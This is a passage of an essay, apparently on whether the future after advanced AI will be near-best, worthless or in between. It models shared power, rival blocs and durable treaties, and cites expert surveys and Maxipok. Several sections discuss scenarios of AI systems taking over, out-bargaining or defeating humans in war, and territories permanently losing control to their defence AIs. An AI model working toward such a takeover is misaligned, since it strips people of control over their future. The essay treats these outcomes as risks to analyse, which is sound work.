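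People might be bad at imagining bliss they have never felt. The human range of joy and pain might also be a poor guide to what is possible, because of how we evolved. A predator could end an ancestor's chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing good that could happen in so short a time mattered as much. Natural selection therefore gave humans a capacity for terrible pain without an equally strong capacity for joy. Minds with a different origin might have joys as intense as our worst agonies.

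The comparison gets harder still if something other than pleasure matters. If getting what one wants is good in itself, we'd need to know whether a being with much stronger desires gains more when they are satisfied, and there is no agreed way to compare. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, we'd need to know whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the extremity of the best, which seems right. Evidence that distinguishes a ratio of 1,000 from a ratio of 50 would be hard to find, and the argument depends on the larger ratio.

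### When modest failures multiply

Futures might also fall far short of the best because several things have to go well together. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the future's value as a product of factors rather than a sum. If five factors each reach 70% of their ideal level, the average is 70%, but the product is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. One very low factor can make the product even smaller, even when the others are high. Six factors at 94%, 98%, 3%, 89%, 99% and 87% average 78%, but their product is about 2%.

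Wellbeing in a single life seems to work somewhat like this. A person with good friends, satisfying work and plenty of money may still have a fairly poor life if they are severely depressed. A civilisation's size would be one factor in its value, at least on views that add up everyone's wellbeing. A flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a flourishing solar system, yet the people in the solar system might never feel that anything was missing.

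The value of the future also depends on how the civilisation treats digital minds. If owners could do what they liked with them, most minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If digital minds had full voting rights, they might soon outnumber human voters and decide almost everything, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance. It isn't obvious which policy would be the cautious one.

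The same difficulty arises with wellbeing. A civilisation that could design its own members would have to choose between, for example, beings in constant bliss with no friendships or knowledge, and beings with rich and varied lives but less pleasure. Either choice would waste nearly all the achievable value according to some serious view of what matters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a rich, peaceful and free society could get one of these questions badly wrong without its citizens noticing, as many past societies did with slavery, though they don't claim to know the right answers. They also suspect that utopia may look nearer than it is, just as people tend to believe that one more achievement would make their lives close to ideal, and then raise their standards once they have it.

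Even if only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, futures may or may not cluster near the two extremes of value. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill score each future by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 3%, and three-quarters of futures score below 3.4%. Only one future in a thousand scores above about 48%, which they treat as the best feasible score.

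This distribution has a single peak, at zero, and a long thin tail. Only about 1.5% of futures have at least half the value of the best feasible one, and they don't form a second cluster. Futures below that threshold contribute 84% of the average value, so someone facing this distribution would have good reason to care about raising a future from 3% to 6% of the best feasible value, which doubling any single factor would do. On its own, the product model therefore counts against Dichotomy, even though it makes near-best futures rare.

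The result changes if the factors rise and fall together. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Beyond Maxipok* that a great future requires so many correct decisions that nobody will make them all by luck. Great futures would therefore be ones in which some decision-making process reliably gets things right, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. This produces a real second peak. He tentatively puts a fair amount of probability on empty futures, a fair amount on great ones, and a little on hellish ones. He groups the many futures that are merely fine or bad with the empty ones, because their value is so small next to that of the great and hellish ones. He puts only a little probability on futures with a sizeable fraction, but not nearly all, of the best value.

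The value of the future depends heavily on how close to perfect the process that shapes it is. Suppose that value is the product of 20 factors. A process that brought each factor to 99% would achieve about 82% of the possible value, while one that brought each to 95% would achieve 36%, and one that brought each to 90% would achieve 12%. If processes varied across the full range of quality, the futures they led to would be spread out too. Futures would cluster near the two extremes only if good processes improved themselves until they were almost flawless. Cotton-Barratt expects something like this, since a process that decided well would make sure that its successor decided at least as well. His argument is therefore a version of the argument from convergence and is no stronger.

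Cotton-Barratt's clusters also don't correspond to whether humans stay in control. He warns about a thoughtful dictatorship that reflects for a long time and still misses what is valuable. Humans would be in charge and its subjects might live well, but this future would be worth about as much as an empty universe. If most human-run futures were like this, Dichotomy could be true, but keeping control of AI would do little to secure a great future.

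### Dividing up the future

MacAskill and Assadi offer two objections that they think apply however the previous arguments turn out. One is that different groups may end up with different parts of the universe, perhaps permanently if defence is much easier than attack. Suppose 30% of all resources go to people who put them to the best use, and the other 70% go to uses a thousand times worse. The future then achieves 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 30%, of its potential value. With a different division it could achieve 10% or 60%. These intermediate outcomes are possible even if the best uses are far better than the rest, which was supposed to push futures towards the two extremes.

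Individuals can also divide their resources. Someone who owned a galaxy might spend half of it on what is truly valuable, a third on a mistaken cause and the rest on private amusement. Even if most groups converge, that doesn't restore the two clusters as long as the others own a substantial share.

If value has a low upper limit, 30% of the universe could be more than enough to reach it. Dividing the universe is then harmless only if the other owners produce nothing bad. If some of them create suffering and there is no limit to how bad things can get, they could make the total anything from slightly worse to catastrophic.

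A defender of Dichotomy can reply that dividing the universe among very many groups would make the total value more predictable. Suppose a million groups each have an independent 30% chance of putting their territory to the best use. The share of the universe that goes to the best use will then almost certainly lie between 29.8% and 30.2%. With only ten groups, it could easily be 10% or 50%. So with enough groups, nearly every future that reaches the division is worth about the same, and every future that ends earlier is worth nothing. The distribution still has two sharp peaks, but the upper one is at 30% rather than near 100%. Changing one group's mind would alter the total by a millionth, so the most important task would be to survive until the division.

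This reply shows that division alone doesn't guarantee a spread of outcomes, but it depends heavily on the groups being independent. A million groups that all left the same planet within a century would share much of their history, and perhaps the same few AI advisers. Anything that affected them all before they left could move the whole total. If better public debate raised each group's chance from 30% to 33%, the value of the future would almost certainly rise by about a tenth, because there are so many groups. Dichotomy requires that no action could shift outcomes away from the two peaks, so one such early influence would refute it.

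Cotton-Barratt accepts that a future divided between groups could have intermediate value, but thinks trade makes this less likely. As with the traditionalists and utilitarians, the result would depend on what each group wants and who gets the gains from trade.

### Averaging over uncertainty

The second general objection is based on how little anyone knows about these questions. Someone might give a 50% chance to a theory on which the future scores either 0 or 100, with even odds, and a 50% chance to a theory on which every score in between is equally likely. Combining the two gives a 25% chance of 0, a 25% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of something in between. The combined distribution isn't dichotomous, even though the person gives Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true.

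MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too simple, because the stakes might be higher under one theory than under the other. Suppose that on a common scale, the best future is worth 1,000 if the first theory is true but only 1 if the second is. The combined distribution then has a 25% chance of 1,000 and a 75% chance of something between 0 and 1, which makes it almost completely dichotomous. People who were unsure which theory was true would have reason to act as though the first were, because their choices would matter much more in that case.

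So the objection depends on whether the stakes are higher when Dichotomy holds. One suggestion is that the stakes are higher if civilisations converge on the good, because convergence would show that there are objective moral truths, and nothing would matter as much without them. Neither half is convincing. Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truths can care about suffering as much as anyone else. And objective truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, since future rulers might ignore them.

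Whether the other two arguments succeed depends on how to compare value between moral theories, a problem with no accepted solution. One approach is to assume that the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes, or between the best outcome and one with no value, is the same on every theory. The best future then matters equally on every theory, and Dichotomy gets no extra weight. Another approach is to assume that some ordinary event, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on every theory.

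On the stubbed-toe method, the best future is worth more if the extremity of the best is true than if it is false. None of the methods that MacAskill and Assadi consider makes the best future worth more if value has an upper limit than if it doesn't. This is intuitive, because we wouldn't expect unusually high stakes from a theory that limits how good things can get.

They also object that the stubbed-toe method can make decisions depend entirely on the most extravagant theory anyone could think of. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the best use of resources being 1,000 times better than ordinary uses, a 1% chance to its being 100,000 times better and a 0.1% chance to its being ten billion times better. Multiplying each ratio by its probability gives 100, 1,000 and ten million. The least likely theory dominates the sum, and an even more extreme theory would dominate it in turn. Unless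 the probabilities fall faster than the ratios rise, the sum has no finite value.

The difficulty is real, but it isn't unique to Dichotomy. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by unlimited amounts of value faces it, including people who want to improve the long-run future in other ways. Physical limits on what a joule of energy can do might also rule out the most extreme ratios. If the argument from uncertainty succeeded, it would give people who don't know whether Dichotomy is true a reason not to plan as though it were, but Dichotomy might still be true.

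### A weaker claim

Some people sympathetic to the two-outcome picture would reject Dichotomy as MacAskill and Assadi define it. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that they chose an implausibly strong version to attack. He guesses that Bostrom wouldn't have accepted it either.

He finds a weaker version much more appealing. It concerns only things that could become locked in, would predictably affect the total value of the future, and would move it away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these would make the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without the lock-in. Each of those would then count as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone died. He accepts that dividing the universe evenly between a good civilisation and a useless one would be an exception, but he thinks the claim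 could be true often enough to guide many decisions.

Under the product model, he would be right about a lock-in that permanently held one factor at 5% of what it would otherwise have been, since the future would lose 95% of its value. He would also be right about a broader lock-in that held six factors at 60%, since 0.6⁶ is about 5%. A ban on moral inquiry might do this, because it would prevent a civilisation from correcting any of its other mistakes. But a lock-in that reduced a single factor to 70% would lose only 30% of the value, and nobody has shown that such cases are rare. A somewhat unfair allocation of star systems could easily be one of them.

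Under the weaker claim, how much a lock-in loses also depends on what would have happened without it. If a civilisation that kept its options open would usually reach a near-best future, closing them off could easily lose 90% of the value. If it would probably have ended up with a mediocre future, many lock-ins would lose much less, and some would be improvements. The claim covers only changes for the worse, so it doesn't rule out large gains from, say, raising the share of resources that goes to the best use from 30% to 40%.

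## What lies between the extremes, and would it last?

Dichotomy is easier to judge with specific examples. The five futures below lie between the extremes in human control, in value, or in both.

### Five intermediate futures

AI systems might take over and still leave humanity a small share of the universe. For example, they might keep all the military power, settle nearly everything within reach and give humans a ten-billionth of the star systems. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so humans would have about a trillion, or more than a hundred for every person alive today. People could live long, healthy lives and govern themselves locally, but they would have no say over anything else and no remedy if the AI systems later took their star systems back.

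Whether this future wasted its potential would depend mostly on the AI systems, since they would own almost all of its resources. If their civilisation had no value, and value is proportional to resources, the future would achieve at most a ten-billionth of its potential value. If their civilisation was full of flourishing minds, the future could be close to the best possible one, with humans playing a very minor part.

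Humans and AI systems might instead share a political system. For example, people might elect one chamber of a parliament and AI systems the other, with every major law needing the approval of both. Each side might also own property and command part of the army. People could block any major law they opposed, but they couldn't pass one alone. The vetoes would also stop some good laws. If each chamber independently approved 80% of good proposals, only 64% would pass. Such a future might be decent and still fall well short of its potential. Much would depend on the founding terms, such as the legal rights of digital beings, which Forethought lists among the things that could become locked in after AGI.

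Rival blocs might also settle into a balance in which each can ruin the others but not conquer them. One might be a federation of democracies, another a dictatorship and a third a territory where AI systems rule. How people lived would depend on where they were born. If the three blocs are equal in size and achieve 60%, 20% and 0% of what their territories could yield, the average is about 27%. If each also spends a quarter of its resources on weapons, the average falls to 20%.

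A future can have intermediate value even if nobody disputes who is in charge. In MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense utopia, happy, peaceful people can live on Earth or elsewhere and choose among many cultures, while science advances safely. Suppose also, though the original description doesn't say so, that these people are content and never ask whether they could do much better. They hold all the power and hardly anyone complains. They have achieved most of the possible value if value has a low upper limit, but only about one part in 10²² if value adds up without limit and a similar population could live around every accessible star.

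AI might supply the wealth for such a world more easily than the happiness. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that, if AI progress is rapid, advanced economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. At that rate, an economy doubles in size about every seven years. That growth would not guarantee that people are as wonderfully happy as the utopia requires.

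Finally, people might spend centuries dealing with one AI failure after another. For example, a swarm of AI agents might shut down ports one year, and automated fraud might bring down a banking system a few years later. Each time, governments and companies would switch the systems off, repair the damage and carry on. People would stay in charge and grow richer on average, but they would always have to guard against the next failure.

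Some forecasts for the next few years look rather like this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revised. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% under business as usual, with catastrophe meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the estimates fell when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

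If a catastrophe of this size had a 10% chance of happening in every five-year period, there would be two per century on average, and an 88% chance of at least one. But the financial threshold is fairly low. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage without threatening human control of the planet. On Apollo Research's scale, a loss of control this costly would count as bounded.

The failures themselves would reduce the future's potential only slightly, even if they delayed everything else by a thousand years, because civilisation could last for billions of years. Almost all the value would depend on what happened afterwards.

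### What AI researchers expect

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In one question, it asks them to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say what they expect the "overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answer by dividing 100% among five outcomes.

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers the question, and 2,704 answered (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The table shows their answers beside the medians from the much smaller 2016 survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

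| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

Medians needn't add up to 100%, so the combined probability of the middle outcomes has to be calculated from means. In 2023, researchers' mean probabilities for the three middle outcomes added up to 68%. If most researchers accepted the two-outcome view, that total would be close to zero.

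An average can hide a lot of disagreement. The middle outcomes would average 68% if everyone gave them a 68% probability, but also if 68% of people were certain of them and the rest were certain of an extreme. The gap between the mean and the median for "extremely good" suggests that a minority gave it a very high probability.

A bigger problem is that the five outcomes don't match the ones philosophers argue about. Common-sense utopia would easily count as "rapid growth in human flourishing", so a researcher would probably call it extremely good, but on some views of value it is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. Someone who accepts Dichotomy could put nearly every outcome researchers have in mind into the cluster near zero. The question also leaves out who would hold power and how long the "long run" is, so one person might picture fifty years and another a million. The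 answers are decent evidence that AI researchers don't think either paradise or extinction is nearly certain, but poor evidence about how much of the universe's potential anyone will realise.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. On average, they gave an 18.3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of this question, 26% of respondents gave such outcomes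 at least a one-in-four chance.

That leaves more than 80% on average for other futures, including middling and superb ones. The 18.3% does not all belong at the bottom of the earlier scale either. A researcher who imagined people living comfortably under AI systems that nobody could overrule might call that future permanent disempowerment in answer to one question and "on balance good" in answer to the other.

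Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the concern that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey was asked two different questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings, and that three of the wordings produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. This answers the worry that the wording skewed the results fairly well, but the people who replied may still differ from those who didn't, which matters when only 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies were also probably under-represented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less. If the results are biased towards alarm, the true share for the middle is presumably higher than 68%.

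In a newer survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The sample is too small to settle much, and the percentages are shares of people rather than probabilities, so they don't show how uncertain each person was.

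Researchers' worries fit a world of repeated failures better than a single takeover. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were as concerned about a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But people can worry most about the harm they think is most likely and still think that another would be far worse.

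No one, including these people, is an expert on the next million years. Knowing how to train a neural network helps a little with predicting what AI will do in 2040, and hardly at all with predicting whether a treaty signed that year will still be in force in the year 500,000.

### Why the middle might be likely

The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* gives reasons for expecting the future to resemble the present, as "a compromise between many different stakeholders, including individual humans". One reason is that the author expects AI's power to grow gradually.

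*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on AI progress beyond the human level, grants that extending the trends of the past decade leads to forecasts that sound like science fiction, but it also seriously considers what could slow or halt progress after AGI. It mentions Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that AGI might be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. If they are right, no group would gain a large enough lead to take everything, and AI wouldn't be transformative by the usual definition.

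Someone who expects an extreme outcome can accept that progress will be gradual and argue that this only delays the outcome. If AI systems eventually become too capable for humans to resist, whether that takes five years or fifty makes little difference to the final outcome, unless people use the extra time well. Slow progress also makes gradual disempowerment more likely, since people have longer to become dependent on AI without noticing.

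The essay also describes machine intelligence as much more "jagged" than the two-outcome picture assumes. AI systems might be superhuman at mathematics and science but not at anything else. People would then keep some important jobs, perhaps in politics or in running large organisations, and so keep some bargaining power.

Uneven AI capabilities help prevent a takeover only if it requires a skill that the systems lack and can't easily acquire. A superhuman scientist with no talent for politics might design a weapon that let it take over without any. It might also build a successor without that weakness, or work with another system that had different strengths. Unevenness seems a good reason to expect a confusing period in which humans are ahead in some areas and far behind in others, but it gives little reason to expect that period to last, especially once AGI has arrived.

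The remaining reason is that trade with AIs may be easier than people suppose. A familiar argument in economics is that an AI system better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them, because it could then spend its own time on whatever it did best.

But gains from trade can be tiny. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and does ten times as much in an hour as a person does. Nobody would pay the person more than 10 cents an hour for the same work. Both sides gain from the deal, but the person can't live on it if food and shelter cost 50 cents for every hour worked. Humans would need something else to sell, such as land, and a way to stop the AI systems from taking it. Trade therefore sustains an intermediate outcome only while robbery is difficult or forbidden.

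The essay recommends improving the odds by giving much more attention to the welfare of AI systems, partly to show future AIs that humans want to cooperate and trade. This might work with AI systems that have interests of their own and remember how people behaved. A system that could take what it wanted without losing anything would have no selfish reason to reward humans for treating AIs well.

These arguments make a long intermediate period more plausible than it is in the simple story. They are much weaker evidence that this would be the final state, because each depends on AI systems being limited in some way, and those limits could disappear.

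### Is the middle only a stage?

Call a world "contested" if neither humans nor AI systems have permanent control. As a simple model, suppose that in each century, a contested world has a 2% chance of coming under permanent human rule and a 1% chance of coming under permanent AI rule. Otherwise it stays contested.

A contested world has a 97% chance of staying contested for one century and about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of staying contested for 100 centuries. By then, about 63% of the worlds that began contested are under permanent human rule and 32% are under permanent AI rule. Over a long enough time, no contested worlds remain, and worlds under human rule outnumber those under AI rule by two to one.

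The final split depends on the ratio between the chances and not on their size. With chances of 0.2% and 0.1%, about 74% of worlds would still be contested after 100 centuries, and someone living in one could easily believe that the balance was permanent. The result would still be two to one in the end. In general, if the chance per century of reaching permanent state *i* is *r*ᵢ, the share of worlds that finish there is

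*r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ).

If there is also a 1% chance per century that the world reaches a durable division of power, which neither side can overturn, the chances add up to 4% per century. Half of all worlds then end up under human rule, a quarter under AI rule and a quarter divided. Division has a small chance in any one century but makes up a quarter of outcomes because it is as permanent as the others.

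Intermediate outcomes also persist if the extremes aren't permanent. Suppose there is no durable division, but every period of human or AI rule has a 1% chance per century of collapsing back into a contest. Worlds then keep moving between these states, and in the long run a quarter of them are contested at any given time.

| Assumption | Human rule | AI rule | Contested | Durable division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
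| Human and AI rule are permanent | 67% | 33% | 0% | None |
| A durable division is also possible | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Human and AI rule can collapse | 50% | 25% | 25% | None |

The numbers are invented, and the least realistic assumption is that the chances stay constant. The chance of anyone winning might fall if the two sides learned to manage their rivalry. If the combined 3% chance halved every century, about 94% of worlds would stay contested forever. The chance might instead rise if AI systems kept getting stronger while humans didn't, and then the contest would end sooner.

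History offers little help in estimating the risk that one power will take over the world. Nobody has ruled the whole world in the 50 centuries or so since the first states appeared. But even if the risk were 3% a century, there would be about a 22% chance of going that long without a takeover, so the record doesn't rule out a risk this high.

The model also covers only control, not how good the outcome is. The contest could end in permanent human rule over a common-sense utopia that never aimed higher. That world would be at an extreme in control but might stay in the middle in value forever. The same could be true if AIs ruled permanently and humans lived well on a small share. Showing that every contest eventually ends therefore doesn't show that the future will be either superb or worthless.

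### Could a division of power last?

The case for a durable division rests mainly on enforced treaties and defensible territory. A treaty can last if both sides would do worse by fighting. Suppose AI groups would have a 90% chance of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the winner with the rest. By fighting, the AI groups could expect to end up with 72% of the original resources and humans with 8%. Both sides would do better under any peace that gives the AI groups between 72% and 92%, so humans might keep anywhere from 8% to 28%.

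If the AI groups became strong enough to have a 99% chance of winning a war, the share humans could keep would shift to between about 1% and 21%. If better weapons also meant that a war would destroy only a hundredth of everything, humans could keep at most 2%. In this example, peace always remains possible, but it can become a very bad deal for humans, and much of what they keep depends on war staying destructive.

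A side that expects to grow weaker also has a reason to fight early, while it still has a chance. A promise from the stronger side to be generous later doesn't help much, because that side could break it without consequence. A treaty enforced by jointly built AI systems could let the humans keep 28% even after they had no chance of winning a war. But they would have to check the systems' loyalty alongside a partner that might understand those systems far better than they do.

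Such a treaty also makes it unclear who is in charge. If the enforcers are stronger than everyone else and nobody can amend their instructions, they are a dominant institution, even if all they do is keep the peace. The human and AI groups divide the resources and make most of the decisions, but neither has final authority over the division itself. The label "contested world" would fit this arrangement poorly, and "AI takeover" only slightly better.

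Defensible territory would require less trust, because each group could keep what it had whatever the others promised. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values might even stabilise with little deliberate effort. This could happen if technology had matured, people no longer died of old age, anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal, and AI systems were equally good at gathering power whatever their ultimate goals. They describe this combination as "not very unlikely". None of these conditions requires a single ruler, so a divided world could stabilise as readily as a united one.

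But the groups might not have secure borders until they had spread far into space, and they would have to keep the peace until then. The model assumes a contested world has a 3% chance of ending each century, which gives it an 86% chance of lasting five centuries but only a 22% chance of lasting 50 centuries. If secure borders depend on settling other galaxies, which takes millions of years, the groups would have to rely on treaties or luck for almost all of that time.

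Secure borders can't preserve the balance between humans and AI inside them. Suppose humans hold a hundred separate territories, each of which relies on its own AI systems for defence and has a 1% chance per century of permanently losing control to them. After 100 centuries, humans would still run about 37 of the territories. Eventually they would run none, even if no border had moved. A permanent division among blocs is therefore easier to sustain than one between humans and AI systems, which would last only if at least some human blocs brought their own risk of losing control close to zero.

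A durable division among blocs seems possible, and treaties could lead to one. The 1% assigned to it in the model is a guess, and the right figure could be 0.1% or 10%. People who are confident that intermediate outcomes are only temporary need a reason to put the figure near zero. The difficulty of reaching a stable division isn't enough, since permanent human or AI rule would be difficult to reach too.

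### Does a long future need very low risk?

Another argument against a lasting middle is that a world of rivals with terrible weapons runs some risk of destroying itself. If that risk were 1% a century, civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average and have effectively no chance of reaching a million. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about one in 14,000 per century. So civilisation either finds an arrangement that makes the risk very low or has a short future.

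Even a modest risk of catastrophe, if it never shrinks, is almost certain to lead to one over millions of years. This matters to anyone who thinks most of the possible value lies that far away. One objection is that people might manage such a risk indefinitely, as they have so far managed the risk of nuclear war. They might do so for a few thousand years, which could satisfy anyone who cares mainly about the next ten generations.

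A long future may be unlikely, but that isn't a reason to ignore it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 1% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to one in ten million a century. The expected length of the future is then about 100 million years, and the unlikely case contributes more than 99.9% of it. Someone who values a very long future therefore has reason to care most about whether civilisation has a decent chance of reaching the lower level of risk.

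The argument is sound, but it only requires the risk of destruction to fall, not the risk that one side wins. A contested world could be very safe from extinction and still end in a takeover next century, while a single world government could be secure against every rival and then destroy everyone by mistake. A very low risk of destruction rules out the world of repeated failures as a permanent state, unless the failures stay small, but it doesn't by itself rule out shared power or a balance between blocs.

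A single authority might still be the better choice in practice. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% chance of extinction this century, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time, through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. They conclude that the government would be a mistake, since a 99% chance of the full value is worth more than a guaranteed 95% of it.

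Their conclusion depends on the danger ending with the century. If it came back every century and only the government could prevent it, the divided world would have a 95.1% chance of surviving five centuries and a 94.1% chance of surviving six. At six centuries or more, the government would be the better choice for the long run. The blocs could avoid this choice if a treaty on bioweapons alone worked as well as a world government, because they could then stay independent in everything else. The treaty's inspectors would have to catch every serious violation for as long as anyone knew how to make the weapons.

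## What should be decided now, and what left open?

A world government that ended the danger from bioweapons would also settle, perhaps forever, who governs and how. Anyone deciding whether to accept it has to weigh survival against everything else that affects how good the future is, and consider whether people could make the same choice more wisely later.

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people pursuing the impartial good (that is, caring equally about everyone, whenever they live) should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". He defines this as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule ranks actions by that probability alone, even if some futures that avoid catastrophe are much better than others.

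### Survival and quality in one formula

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi split the impact of an action into a part that Maxipok counts and a part that it leaves out:

Δ*EV*ₓ = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

- *x* is the action under consideration, and *b* is a baseline action, in which people simply waste the time or money they control.
- Δ*EV*ₓ is how much more expected value *x* produces than *b*.
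- *P*ₓ and *P*_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe after *x* and after *b*.
- *K*ₓ and *K*_b are the expected values of the future after *x* and after *b*, if no existential catastrophe occurs.

The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero, so the expected value is *P*ₓ*K*ₓ for *x* and *P*_b*K*_b for the baseline. The right-hand side is the difference between these two values. MacAskill and Assadi call (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b the action's existential impact and *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b) its trajectory impact.

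In their example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, then *P*_b is 0.99, *P*ₓ is 1, *K*_b is 100 and *K*ₓ is 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1. The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The net effect is −4, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government. The government would break even only if it removed a 5% risk of extinction.

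The split leaves out actions that make a catastrophe less bad. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that developers should try to give AI systems good values partly in case the systems take over. A system that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and build a worthwhile civilisation elsewhere. If a takeover has a 20% chance and better training would raise the value of the resulting future from 0 to 10, the training adds 2 points of expected value. That is twice the world government's existential impact, but neither term includes it if the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill admits that developers who failed badly enough to allow a takeover would probably also have failed to instil good values.

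### In defence of Maxipok

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be worth following even if it sometimes leads to bad choices. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the much stricter claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long run, any action close to the best overall is also nearly as close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. In their illustrative figures, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must have at least 88% of the greatest possible impact on preventing existential catastrophe. A few real cases like the world government would refute this claim, but they would not make Maxipok a bad rule of thumb unless such cases were common and some other rule did better.

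MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people attend to "grand challenges", issues on which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. People can use this criterion to identify important issues, such as the rights of digital beings, but not to choose what to do about them. A government that gave up Maxipok for this broader approach would have to estimate losses like the 5% for itself, and a leader who disliked some safety measure could easily produce a large estimate.

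Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on, but mainly where it concerns preventing extinction. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, though they would never agree on which values should guide its future. Existential catastrophe also includes permanent dystopia, and each government might regard a world run on its rivals' principles as dystopian. An agreement to avoid extinction would therefore cover only part of Maxipok.

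### The value of waiting

Maxipok gives no direct guidance on when to commit to something irreversible. Economists took up that question in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) developed the idea that keeping an irreversible choice open has a value of its own.

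The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows roughly what the farms would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can find out what the forest is worth and still clear it later. A standard cost-benefit study compares the average value of the forest with the value of the farms, as though the government had to choose today, and so undervalues waiting.

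The same reasoning applies to political orders. Suppose humanity can commit permanently to order A or order B. Order A is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 20, and order B is certain to be worth 60. Committing to either now has an expected value of 60. If people wait until they know what A is worth, they will choose A if it is worth 100 and B if A is worth only 20, for an average of 80. If the delay loses 5, waiting is worth 75.

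The information is worth 20, the difference in value between choosing after the facts are in and choosing before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it. The result doesn't assume that people dislike risk, but it does require that they will learn something and can postpone the choice. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the matching rule that investors should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information.

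In politics, the weak assumption is that people are free to postpone a decision, because somebody else may act first. Let *q* be the chance that, while everyone waits, a dictator or a rogue AI permanently imposes a worthless order. If the loss of 5 applies whether or not this happens, waiting is worth 80(1 − *q*) − 5, which is more than 60 only if *q* is below 18.75%. The less people learn by waiting, the lower this threshold is.

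| What people learn by waiting | Value of waiting if nobody interferes | Waiting wins while the chance of an imposed order is below |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what A is worth | 75 | 18.75% |
| A verdict on A that is right 80% of the time | 67 | 9.7% |
| Nothing | 55 | Never |

Waiting can also do damage directly. The OECD chapter points out that delaying action on global warming avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. It also mentions a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, a precise theory of delay is of limited use to people who don't know how to compare order A with order B.

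### Slowing the arrival of AGI

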